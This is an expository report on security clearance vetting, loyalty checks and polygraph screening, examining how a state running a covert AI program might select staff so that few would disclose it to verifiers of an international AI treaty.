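# Security vetting and personnel selection as filters against disclosure in secret programs

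## What is personnel vetting meant to prevent, and why does it matter for an AI treaty?

Personnel vetting is how an employer decides whom to trust with sensitive work. Governments that run secret programs rely on it most. Before hiring, investigators look into a candidate's record, finances, foreign contacts and sometimes political beliefs. If the findings satisfy them, the government grants a security clearance, which allows the person to receive classified information up to a stated level. The checks usually continue in some form after hiring. Vetting's chief aim is to keep out people who would hand secrets to a foreign state, but it also affects how many people inside a program would be willing to expose it, whether intended or not.

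That willingness matters to proposals for restricting AI development by treaty. A state that signs such a treaty will want a verifier, meaning a state or international body that checks whether a party is keeping the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that without verification states may be unable to make deals they would otherwise want, much as two players in a prisoner's dilemma fail to cooperate though both would gain. It distinguishes unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state helps to demonstrate its own compliance. A covert AI program (AI development that a state hides from the other parties to the treaty) rules out most cooperative methods, because no government will demonstrate compliance at a site it denies having.

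Unilateral verification also has gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might fail below that size. It also cites an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million to an owning company, and of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Human sources might fill some of the gap, and five of the eight treaty proposals compared in the paper include protections for whistleblowers. The verifier therefore hopes that somebody inside the forbidden program will speak, but the state running the program decides who gets inside.

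No such treaty exists. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Ahead of a November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes an unwritten understanding from that summit that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. It also reports President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". None of this restricts what either country may build, and verification of limits on AI development has so far only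 been proposed.

### Disclosure, whistleblowing and espionage

Disclosure means deliberately telling an outsider that a secret program exists or what it does. The outsider may be a verifier, a journalist, a legislator or a foreign government. Careless remarks do not count. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses to expose or stop conduct they believe is wrong or unlawful. Espionage is secretly passing protected information to a foreign state, whatever the motive.

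These definitions overlap because whistleblowing is defined by the motive and espionage by the recipient. An engineer who secretly warns a foreign government, convinced that the work endangers everyone, is both a whistleblower and a spy. One who sells the program's plans to a foreign service is only a spy, and one who goes to a legislator at home because the program breaks the law is only a whistleblower.

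Under an AI treaty, that double role could be common. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft requires the treaty's technical body to pass all the information it receives to both countries. An American who reported a hidden American data centre to that body would therefore also be informing China, even if the body withheld the informant's name. American security officers might well call that espionage, regardless of the treaty's terms.

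*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whistleblower programs from spying by whether the inspected state consents. It suggests that a government may accept a formal whistleblower program as legitimate and let its employees talk privately with the verifier, but would be unlikely to do the same for spies. This consent is less useful when the government is hiding something, because it could send only the staff of its declared laboratories to the talks. The verifier could, however, look for missing names in publication records and on social media.

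Vetting designed to catch spies may not stop whistleblowers. Investigators look for reasons why somebody might sell secrets or yield to pressure, such as debts, relatives abroad, a hidden affair, or a habit of lying. A whistleblower may have none of these, and may develop a motive only after joining and learning what the program does. Some qualities that investigators favor, such as honesty and respect for the law, could also make an employee more likely to object if a program turns out to be unlawful.

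There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Some governments add a loyalty check, which examines a person's political allegiance, associations or beliefs rather than general reliability, and so bears more directly on who will protest. A state could pass over anyone who has publicly warned about advanced AI. People who distrust the government may never apply. And if employees could disclose only to a foreign power, those who would refuse its money might also refuse to confide in it. The net effect is an empirical question, and it could differ between checks on debts and checks on beliefs.

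### Why a program stays quiet

Vetting is only part of the explanation when nothing leaks. At least four things can keep a program quiet, and they work differently.

The selection effect is the change in a workforce's disclosure rate that comes from who is in it, rather than from the penalties or controls they face. Deterrence reduces disclosure among people already inside by making them fear detection and punishment. Compartmentation divides the work so that each person learns only what their task requires, and a person who does not know that a program is forbidden cannot report it. A small headcount reduces the number of people who might talk.

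Vetting in the ordinary sense involves both selection and deterrence. Continuous evaluation, which means checking cleared people throughout their employment through records, reports and monitoring, may remove some employees who would have disclosed secrets. It also reminds the rest that they are being watched.

A verifier can weaken deterrence by offering asylum or anonymity, but it cannot undo selection, because the people the state turned away are not in the program. Outside observers also cannot easily tell why an agency has no leaks, since its staff may be loyal, afraid, or too poorly informed to have anything to disclose. The same problem affects comparisons between a secret agency and a commercial company. The two differ in penalties and secrecy rules as well as in people, so the raw gap between their leak rates would tend to overstate the effect of selection alone.

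Compartmentation and headcount together determine the number of knowing insiders, people who understand enough of a program to recognise that it is secret and forbidden. Headcount alone is a poor guide to that number. Baker and colleagues list the staff who would have information about a large undeclared computing cluster: researchers and engineers, the officials who order the violation, specialists who defeat the monitoring equipment, construction and maintenance crews, guards, suppliers of chips and energy, and people in finance, procurement and legal work. Some of them may not understand what the information means. An electrician, for example, may know how much power the building draws but believe that it serves a weather agency. He is not a knowing insider, though Baker and colleagues point out that even an unwitting employee could expose a false declaration if the verifier asked him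 to compare it with what he knows.

### Expected disclosures

The four causes feed into one relation:

expected disclosures = knowing insiders × years × disclosure rate

The disclosure rate is the number of disclosures per person-year, where a person-year is one knowing insider in a program for one year. Compartmentation and a small headcount limit the number of knowing insiders, while selection and deterrence lower the rate.

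A program with 200 knowing insiders that runs for five years accumulates 1,000 person-years. At an illustrative rate of one disclosure per 1,000 person-years, the expected number of disclosures is one. If insiders decide independently and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. If better selection halves the rate, the expected number falls to 0.5 and the chance to about 39%. If the state instead cuts the number of knowing insiders to 50, the expected number falls to 0.25 and the chance to about 22%. With both changes, the expected number is 0.125 and the chance is about 12%.

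Because the terms multiply, a state can reduce the risk of disclosure by the same amount with either a smaller team or a more reliable one. Each further year adds person-years, which helps the verifier. The assumption of independence is the weakest part. One resignation might embolden colleagues or frighten them, and the most troubled people might speak or leave early, so that the rate falls as the program ages. The relation also doesn't cover whether the message reaches the verifier or whether the verifier believes it.

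### What the AI proposals expect of insiders

Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features built into AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. In their view, each layer could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it in full. The three layers that depend on people rest on the premise that large groups find it hard to collude without somebody disclosing or leaking information. These layers also protect the technical ones, because a state that wanted to tamper with chips, or to swap a compromised design into a chip factory, would need extra accomplices who might reveal the scheme.

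Whistleblower programs are also appealing because they could be set up quickly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate them as highly feasible in under a year, whereas much of the monitoring hardware still needs research. They call such programs "likely a key part" of verifying treaty compliance, even though they assume that the violator is a sophisticated, well-resourced state. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) adds that an international office that received and investigated tips could make cheating less attractive by raising the odds of discovery.

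Even so, Baker and colleagues list the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear, because it "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices". These two factors roughly correspond to the number of knowing insiders and the disclosure rate. A violator could confine the work to a small group of well-vetted, surveilled people, and they note that it might do this simply for security reasons, even if it wasn't specifically trying to prevent whistleblowing. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, but automation could shrink that number, even if projects still need leaders and crews to build and maintain data centres. Rewards, training and offers of asylum might encourage people to speak, but Baker and colleagues leave open whether such incentives would overcome a major state effort to compartmentalise the work and ensure loyalty.

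A similar tension appears in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research. In an informal ranking by costs and benefits, Scher places whistleblowers first among the mechanisms aimed at covert projects. Yet the first violator on his list of threats is a state "highly competent at security", perhaps running a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Whistleblowing would therefore have to work against the violator best equipped to choose and watch its staff. Monitoring hardware is a weak fallback for research that needs few chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, an amount of computing he considers effectively undetectable. Projects with so few chips may well have few people too,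 so verifiers would have the fewest potential whistleblowers in the cases where they most need them.

Scher and colleagues make a more hopeful case in their 2025 draft treaty. They argue that intelligence gathering may not reach work inside a rival's military facilities, that whistleblowers could supply what other sources miss, and that the possibility of their speaking discourages violations. Whistleblowers might come forward because people engaged in clandestine training runs or research "may themselves be concerned about the danger from ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This motive is different from money or a grievance against a superior. In most secret weapons programs, the weapon threatens somebody else. An insider who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, including his own family, has a motive to speak that patriotism does not obviously cancel, and he may believe that speaking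 serves his country.

The draft's provisions, including asylum, aim to make speaking out safer and reduce what people lose by it. The commentary is more cautious about cash rewards, since some may see them as paying citizens for defecting on their own countries. Scher and colleagues also concede that a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large project, but a smaller one might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Following up a disclosure could also be difficult. Credible information can lead to a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council approves by consensus. The United States and China are its founding members, so inspectors would seem to need either country's assent to investigate a report about it.

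Baker and colleagues consider how a violator would select and monitor its staff, both of which reduce disclosure. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues considers what those staff might come to believe about their work, which increases it. Both effects could occur in the same program. A state can decline to hire researchers who already fear superintelligence, but it is much less clear that it can recognise in advance those who will come to fear it after two or three years of seeing the work up close.

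## What do clearance and loyalty checks look for, and how many people do they reject?

American security officers judge candidates mostly by what they have done. They read records, question acquaintances and compare the findings with a written list of warning signs. The list covers debt, drugs and foreign relatives at length, but allegiance only briefly. Other governments have examined political allegiance directly, as the United States did in the late 1940s.

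### A Top Secret case, step by step

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A person can apply for a Top Secret clearance only if a government agency, or a company with a classified contract, sponsors them for a job that needs one. The candidate then fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages on which knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. It covers about ten years of homes, jobs and education, as well as relatives and friends abroad, travel, debts, arrests, drug use, some kinds of mental illness, and membership of groups that use violence to overthrow the government.

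A background investigation follows. More than 100 departments and agencies take part in the clearance system, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of the investigations, and about two dozen other bodies, including several intelligence agencies, do the rest. Investigators search police, court, credit and employment records. They interview the candidate, then people who know him, such as former supervisors, neighbours and the references he named. Interviews can reveal things that no database holds, such as a past threat to expose an employer, but only if someone knows about it and is willing to say so.

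Some intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), add a polygraph examination. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the clearance system, and its *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) forbid adverse action based only on an examiner's technical reading of the chart. A candidate's admissions can therefore harm his case more than the chart does. Refusing a required examination normally ends the case.

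A contractor may start work on an interim clearance while the investigation is running. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* describes a 2017 letter to Congress from the defence agency then responsible for contractors. The letter covered 486 contractors whom the government had refused a clearance that year, after an interim decision between 2014 and 2016. Of these, 165 had held an interim clearance, and 151 of the 165 had problems that they had not disclosed and that the initial checks had missed. The full investigation later found these problems, but in the meantime someone the government would go on to reject could have been working on a classified project.

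Next, an official called an adjudicator decides whether granting access is "clearly consistent" with the national interest. Under ODNI's rules, the adjudicator considers the whole person, including favourable facts, and weighs nine factors, such as how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time and how likely he is to repeat it. Any remaining doubt counts against the candidate. The adjudicator can also approve access with a warning or on conditions such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. An agency can waive a serious problem when the benefit of employing the person clearly outweighs the concern.

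Someone who fails receives a statement of reasons and can reply. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets out the procedure for contractors, and the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals handles disputed cases. ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022) reports that the appeal board reviewed 462 denials in 2021, upheld 335 and granted eligibility in 127, or about 27 percent. Hakamaa, a former background investigator, reports that most of the 627 appeals in 2025 were unsuccessful and that financial problems outnumbered all other issues combined.

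These protections apply mainly to a final decision. *What DCSA Actually Does* explains that permanently removing a contractor's eligibility begins with a statement of reasons, whereas a suspension can stop his work mid-contract. An employee who starts to voice objections could therefore lose access long before anyone proves him unreliable. He remains under continuous evaluation for as long as he holds the clearance.

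### The thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators apply thirteen guidelines that ODNI issued as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, in force since June 2017. The guidelines cover almost everyone who needs a clearance from the executive branch, including contractors, consultants and grant recipients. Members of Congress are exempt, so a whistleblower who goes to a legislator may be talking to someone who has never gone through this process. The table sorts the guidelines by their likely bearing on disclosure.

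| Guideline | Main concern | Bearing on a future whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, terrorism or unlawful force; putting another country's interests first | Direct, though narrow |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, contacts or property abroad that create pressure or divided loyalty | Some, if he wants to share information with foreigners |
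| C. Foreign preference | Serving another state; hiding a foreign passport | Little; aimed at espionage |
| D. Sexual behavior | Crimes, poor judgement, exposure to blackmail | None |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying, breaking rules, betraying confidences | Direct, if he has disclosed before |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth | Little; aimed at people who might sell secrets |
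| G. Alcohol consumption | Impaired judgement and self-control | None |
| H. Drug involvement | Illegal use, misuse of prescriptions | None |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgement or reliability | Little |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offences, with or without a conviction | Some, if he broke the law in a protest |
| K. Handling protected information | Past leaks, careless storage, looking at files without need | Direct, if he has disclosed before |
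| L. Outside activities | Work for foreign bodies or for groups that publish on defence or protected technology | Some, through contacts outside government |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorised access, copying or transfer of data | Some, if he has copied files before |

Guideline A, on allegiance, is narrower than its title suggests, though it seems the natural place to screen for whistleblowers. ODNI writes in it that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. These are mostly acts of sabotage, espionage or sedition, or association and sympathy with people who use force or other illegal means to influence the government. They do not include lawful criticism of government policy. Henderson (2019) notes that most of what people would consider allegiance problems falls under the guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference. The main exception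 is a clause ODNI added to Guideline A in 2017 about placing another country's welfare above that of the United States.

That clause fits a spy better than it fits an engineer who fears superintelligence. The engineer may believe that the program endangers Americans and foreigners alike, in which case he is not preferring another country. Guideline B fits him more closely, since it covers people with foreign connections whose duty to protect information could conflict with a wish to help a foreign person or group by sharing it. A researcher with close friends in foreign laboratories might fall under it, particularly if he had said publicly that safety findings should be shared across borders.

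Guidelines E and K are the most useful to an official who wants to screen out whistleblowers, because they cover earlier disclosures in private employment as well as in government. Guideline E covers releasing a company's proprietary information and breaking a written commitment that was a condition of employment. An engineer who broke a confidentiality agreement by giving a journalist an AI company's internal documents could fail on both counts, even if he had acted to expose a danger. Guideline K treats disclosing protected information to the media as a concern, whether the information is classified or proprietary. Under both guidelines, the passage of time or unusual circumstances can count in the candidate's favour.

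Guideline L covers paid or voluntary service with any organisation, including domestic ones, that analyses or publishes material on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. Read broadly, that could include an institute that studies the risks of AI. Candidates can usually resolve the concern by giving up the position when security officers object, which reduces their outside contacts but doesn't change their opinions.

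None of the thirteen guidelines covers what a candidate would do if he found that his program was illegal. Someone who would disclose such a program, but has never leaked before and pays his bills, would therefore pass most of them easily.

Officials' stated reasons for refusals show the same pattern. In the 486 contractor denials from 2017, Jones reports, officials cited financial considerations 378 times, personal conduct 102 times, drug use 66 times, criminal conduct 63 times, foreign influence 33 times and foreign preference 23 times. Some cases involved several guidelines. The list of reasons did not include allegiance or the handling of protected information, though a separate list of 114 suspensions contained six citations for handling information and one for allegiance. DCSA's (2021) slides for a meeting with industry list five reasons for contractor denials and revocations: crime,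 money, personal conduct, drugs and alcohol.

There may be few denials under Guideline A because disloyal applicants are rare, deterred from applying, or turned away before adjudication. Or adjudicators may seldom have evidence of allegiance, whereas they can easily find debts in a credit report. Either way, the process mostly removes people with money troubles, and whether that removes many who would disclose secrets depends on how closely debt and disclosure are correlated.

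### Rejection rates

The last detailed public figures for intelligence agencies are about a decade old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* cites an ODNI document showing that the NSA denied 9.2 percent of clearances in fiscal year 2014, the CIA 6.5 percent and the FBI 0.1 percent. ODNI warned that the rates might not be comparable because the agencies reported them differently.

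According to Jones, the NSA's denial rate fell to 6.1 percent in fiscal 2015, while the CIA's rose to 8.5 percent. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, denied 7.0 percent, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, denied 4.7 percent. The FBI and the State Department each reported 0.1 percent. ODNI explained that these two may stop processing a candidate when a suitability review finds an automatic disqualifier, and such cases do not count as clearance denials. The FBI may therefore be at least as selective as the CIA and still report almost no denials.

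After that, the public record contains less detail. Jones describes reports for fiscal 2016 and 2017 that replaced the agencies' names with numbers, and one for 2018 that left the section out. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) contains charts of denials and revocations with the values blacked out. It does show that 4,243,937 people were eligible for access in October 2019, about 1.38 million of them at Top Secret. It also records 964,138 approvals during the year, but these combine first-time clearances with renewals, so they cannot be used to calculate a rejection rate among applicants.

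Larger and more recent counts are available for the Department of Defense. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021) reports figures that a lawyer obtained from the department's central adjudication office through a freedom-of-information request. The office denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019, then 3,793 in fiscal 2020, when the pandemic slowed its work. DCSA's *FY20 Year in Review* (2021) puts the office's 2020 caseload at 1,025,005, so denials and revocations equaled 0.37 percent of the caseload. However, that caseload includes more than 100,000 customer service requests and some 59,000 of the lowest-level investigations. Counting only first-time and repeat investigations for Secret and Top Secret clearances leaves 784,754 cases and a ratio of 0.48 percent.

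The figure for fiscal 2021 is even lower, at 0.22 percent. Jones takes the underlying counts from DCSA's annual report for that year, announced in *DoD CAF (Adjudications) FY21 Year In Review Annual Report now available* (2022), with 1,810 cases "Denied Revoked" out of 836,461 adjudicated. This figure has the same problem, because the numerator combines refusals of new people with removals of existing staff, and the denominator includes decisions about general suitability for government work and about identity cards. Jones treats the result as an order of magnitude rather than a rate.

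Even the count of 1,810 is hard to reconcile with other official figures. The freedom-of-information response had recorded 1,421 denials and revocations by late April 2021, which would leave fewer than 400 for the remaining five months. DCSA's October 2021 slides list denials and revocations by source for contractors alone, and these add up to 2,529, more than the supposed total for the whole department. The slides do not include the period covered, so there may be no contradiction. Still, the second digit of any of these percentages is too uncertain to rely on.

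Newer data have worse problems. GAO examined 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee clearances in the third quarter of fiscal 2024, from seven agencies that report on more than 90 percent of clearance holders. It found 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete, or 63 percent in all. Most of the inaccurate ones were wrong by at least half. Statistics on adjudications were more reliable than the rest, but GAO still classed 42 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. In one example Jones takes from the audit, the geospatial agency had reported 839 Top Secret adjudications for contractors that quarter, but its case files showed 142. GAO compared agencies' summaries only with their own case files, so it would have missed errors in the files. The seven agencies were not a random sample, so the 63 percent does not describe federal clearance data in general.

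With those cautions, formal refusal rates seem to be well below 1 percent in most defence work and between about 5 and 9 percent at several intelligence agencies, which a covert AI program would presumably resemble more. Neither figure measures the effect on disclosure, which depends on who is rejected. Suppose an agency rejects 9.2 percent of all applicants. If it rejects future whistleblowers at the same rate, vetting doesn't change their share of the workforce. If it rejects 30 percent of them, their share falls by about 23 percent (0.70 ÷ 0.908 ≈ 0.77). If it rejects none of them, their share rises by about 10 percent, because the agency has removed only other people.

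Even a very low rejection rate could matter if the checks rejected the right people. If one applicant in 100 would eventually disclose, refusing 0.2 percent of applicants would remove a fifth of the future disclosers, provided everyone refused was one of them. Checks that mainly reject debtors are unlikely to be that accurate.

### People whom the denial figures miss

Official denials count only the people rejected at the last stage of selection. Many others drop out earlier because the government pushes them to, or choose not to start the process.

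Employers and agencies reject some candidates before anyone opens a clearance case. A company that needs a cleared engineer quickly has little reason to sponsor one with relatives in China and a history of public protest if another applicant has neither. Agencies can also stop an application during the suitability review, as the FBI and the State Department do. Candidates rejected at these stages may never learn that security was the reason, and clearance statistics don't include them.

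Others leave while the case is open. A candidate may withdraw after an unwelcome question about a foreign bank account, or may tire of waiting and take another job. DCSA's slides from 2021 show that the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases for contractors took between 136 and 181 days on average. GAO found that initial Top Secret clearances took longer and longer from fiscal 2022 to 2025. Long waits probably discourage people with good alternatives most, such as skilled AI researchers. DCSA's slides also list "loss of jurisdiction" as an outcome separate from denial. It normally means that the person no longer holds or seeks the job that required the clearance, so the office closes the case without deciding it.

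Preliminary warnings far outnumber final refusals. The 2021 defence report that Jones examined lists about 16,380 preliminary letters of intent to deny or revoke a clearance, and about 1,744 final letters. The report does not explain either figure, and Jones warns against concluding that nine in ten recipients resolved the concern. Some may have done so, but others may have resigned or had cases still pending at the end of the year.

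The largest group may be those who never apply. People who distrust intelligence agencies, smoke marijuana, or dislike the idea of an investigator questioning their neighbours can choose other work. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 qualified engineers, 300 do not apply, employers or agencies drop 100 early, and another 100 withdraw. Adjudicators refuse 25 of the remaining 500. The official denial rate is 5 percent, although 525 of the original 1,000 are absent from the program.

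Vetting does not cause all of these absences, since pay, location and interest in the work also matter, and not all of them reduce disclosure. A man who avoids secret work because he hates keeping secrets from his wife may be the kind of person who would talk, but one who avoids it because he earns more elsewhere may be no different from those who join. Self-selection probably has a stronger effect than vetting when people know or guess a program's purpose in advance, because they can then refuse on moral grounds. Recruiters for a covert AI program would describe it as something else, so the program would lose part of this benefit.

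### Loyalty checks in the United States after 1947

President Truman introduced the largest American program of loyalty checks through Executive Order 9835 in March 1947, amid fears that communists had entered the federal government. The order covered civilian employees and applicants throughout the executive branch, whether or not they handled secrets.

The procedure began with a search for each person's name in the files of the FBI and other bodies, including the House committee that investigated communists. If the search produced something damaging, the FBI carried out a full investigation and passed the results to a loyalty board in the person's agency. Grounds for removal included espionage, treason, and membership of, or "sympathetic association" with, any organisation the Attorney General had listed as subversive. Employees often could not learn who had accused them. At first a board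 needed reasonable grounds to believe that the person was disloyal, but from 1951 a reasonable doubt about his loyalty was enough.

One ground listed in the order was the deliberate, unauthorised release of confidential government information in circumstances that might indicate disloyalty. A board could in principle have treated a whistleblower as disloyal on that ground, although boards mostly examined memberships, friendships and reading habits.

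Very few people lost their jobs through a formal decision. The historian Landon Storrs estimates that from 1947 to 1956 more than five million people were screened, about 2,700 were dismissed and about 12,000 resigned. This period includes the broader security program that replaced Truman's under President Eisenhower in 1953. Roughly one in 2,000 people screened was dismissed, and more than four resigned for each one dismissed. Some of those resignations will have had other causes, but the ratio supports the view that formal rejections are the smaller part of selection.

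The program's record at finding spies was poor. Seth Richardson, who chaired the board that heard final appeals, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that the FBI had checked about three million people and fully investigated about 10,000 without finding any espionage. At least one spy had been working in government during that period. In 1949 the FBI arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee who was passing documents to the Soviet Union, after American codebreakers read Soviet cables that pointed to her. But many of Moscow's wartime sources had already left government or stopped work by 1947, after a defector exposed them in 1945. The checks may also have deterred an unknown number of recruits.

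No one seems to have measured whether the program reduced disclosure. Officials recorded investigations, hearings and dismissals, but they had no similar group of unscreened employees with whom to compare leaks. The legal standard is the main part of the program that survived. Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 required that employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". ODNI still lists that order among the authorities for the present guidelines and uses nearly the same phrase as its test.

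### Soviet and Chinese political vetting

The Soviet Union relied more on people's biographies when deciding who could have access to secrets. A worker in a secret institute needed a *dopusk*, or admission, which came in three forms. The first gave access to material "of special importance", the second to top secret material and the third to secret material. The KGB checked candidates for the higher forms. Each institute had a First Department, which worked with the KGB, kept the classified papers and watched the people who used them.

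Soviet candidates completed a questionnaire about their ethnic origin, Party membership, convictions and relatives, especially relatives abroad. For decades after the Second World War, it also asked whether they had been prisoners of the Germans or had lived under occupation. The state was looking for links and experiences that might have weakened a person's attachment to it, which is a broader test than one for unlawful acts, and much less fair. The authorities could also refuse an exit visa for years to anyone who had had access to secrets. Soviet Jews who hoped to emigrate therefore had a reason to avoid secret work, which kept out some of the people least attached to the regime.

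Biographical checks could still fail badly, as they did with Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute who gave the CIA large quantities of secret documents between 1979 and 1985. He held his access even though his wife's parents had both been persecuted under Stalin, her mother executed and her father sent to a labour camp for years. He named her family's suffering among his reasons for passing the documents. One case cannot establish how often such checks failed, and no published study appears to compare disclosure among people who held different forms of admission.

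China explicitly requires people who handle state secrets to be politically reliable. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in February 2024 and effective that May, divides people in secret-related posts into core, important and general personnel, according to how much secret material their work involves. Employers must review candidates before appointing them. Candidates must have good "political quality" and conduct, receive secrecy training and sign a pledge. People in these posts need approval to travel abroad, and they remain under restrictions for a set period after leaving. The revised law also states that the Communist Party leads the work of protecting secrets.

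The review draws on an older Chinese practice called political review, or *zhengshen*, which the state also applies to military recruits and many candidates for official posts. Reviewers look at a person's political attitudes and record, and often at their close relatives. Unlike an American adjudicator, a Chinese reviewer can reject a candidate for their views alone. That would make it easier to exclude a researcher who had criticised the Party or called publicly for international control of AI. It would be less effective against a researcher who kept such opinions private, and people who know that the state examines their views have good reason to do that.

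The number of candidates who fail China's political review is not public, nor is any official estimate of the review's effect on disclosure. Political review is only one possible reason why few disclosures from Chinese secret programs are known. The state also controls the press, and foreign intelligence services may have kept some disclosures secret.

### Recent American changes

The United States has moved slightly back towards asking about political agreement, though mostly outside the clearance process. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, issued a Merit Hiring Plan with four short essay questions for applicants to most professional posts. One asked how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities. OPM later told agencies to still consider people who left the essays blank. The policy question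 tested declared support for an administration's program, not loyalty to the country, and applicants could prepare a suitable answer in advance.

The President has also intervened in individual clearances, which adjudicators normally decide by applying the thirteen guidelines. In a memorandum of April 2025 he directed agencies to revoke any clearance held by Miles Taylor, whom he described as a leaker. Taylor, a former homeland security official, had criticised the President anonymously in print while serving in his first administration.

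OPM designed a single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire to replace Standard Form 86 and the shorter forms for less sensitive posts. It is part of a reform that began in 2018, which GAO describes as an attempt to reduce delays, backlogs and inconsistency between agencies. The 2017 guidelines remain the standard for the decision. A question about the President's priorities could affect who joins more than the redesigned form could, because people who object to it can abandon the application, and they would not appear in any count of denials.

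## Can screening before hiring identify people who will later disclose?

Investigators can check whether a candidate has paid his debts, but they have very few past cases from which to predict whether he will talk to a journalist six years later. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal, Wilder (2017) counts 20 arrests for espionage in 1984 and 1985, two unusually busy years. By comparison, 1,220,678 Top Secret clearances were active in 2015. Wilder concludes that there are too few arrested spies to make any meaningful statistical prediction of who will become one. American intelligence agencies instead rely on psychological case studies of people the authorities have already caught.

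### Rare behaviour and false positives

Many people drink too much, quarrel with their managers or run up debts, and nearly all of them keep the secrets they are trusted with. A test that looks for such signs will flag some harmless people as risks, which are called false positives. When disclosure is rare enough, the false positives far outnumber the real cases, even if the test is fairly accurate.

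The standard illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists who looked closely at screening in the US Department of Energy's laboratories. The committee imagined giving a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and compared a sensitive setting, which flags people readily, with a lenient one.

| Setting | Spies flagged | Spies passed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people passed |
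|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the sensitive setting, only about one in 200 flagged employees is a spy. The lenient setting raises this to about one in 20 but misses most of the spies. No setting avoids this trade-off. The committee thought that a test with very few positive results, like the Energy Department's, must miss most of the deceptive people who take it.

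Doctors who screen for rare diseases face a similar problem, and they usually give everyone who tests positive a second, more accurate test. The committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. An agency can investigate all 1,606 flagged employees, at great expense, and might find a spy's secret bank deposits or foreign contacts. But if it is looking for an engineer who may object to the program in three years, no such evidence exists yet.

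### The evidence on polygraphs

The National Research Council committee's example assumed an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar's polygraph chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The committee thought 0.90 was higher than the research justified for screening. The laboratory data sets it examined had a median index of 0.86, and it believed that laboratory results overstate accuracy in practice.

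The underlying research was weak. All 57 studies that the committee used to measure accuracy dealt with specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four of them simulated screening by adding general questions. The committee found one relevant field study of real screening before employment, and it was flawed. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that American science agencies normally require for funding. The committee concluded that polygraphs can separate lies from truth about a specific incident "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested have no training in countermeasures, which are physical or mental tricks for altering the readings. It judged that accuracy is almost certainly lower for screening.

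One reason is that the questions are vague. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. Asking whether someone has ever revealed classified information may trouble a scrupulous person who once said too much at dinner, while a careless person answers no and shows no reaction.

Screening before hiring also requires inferring future conduct from past conduct of a different kind. The National Research Council looked for a plausible theory linking, for example, past drug use to later disclosure of secrets, and found no explicit statement of one. On the day of the examination, a future whistleblower has disclosed nothing and plans nothing, so he can answer every question truthfully and even a perfect lie detector would pass him.

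The committee found the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, but said it might be useful in other ways. People who believe the polygraph works may confess to past violations, avoid new ones, or decide not to apply. These effects seem to depend more on the belief than on the equipment, because the committee found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested on a real polygraph than on an inert machine they believe is real. The effects should be strongest among people with something to hide.

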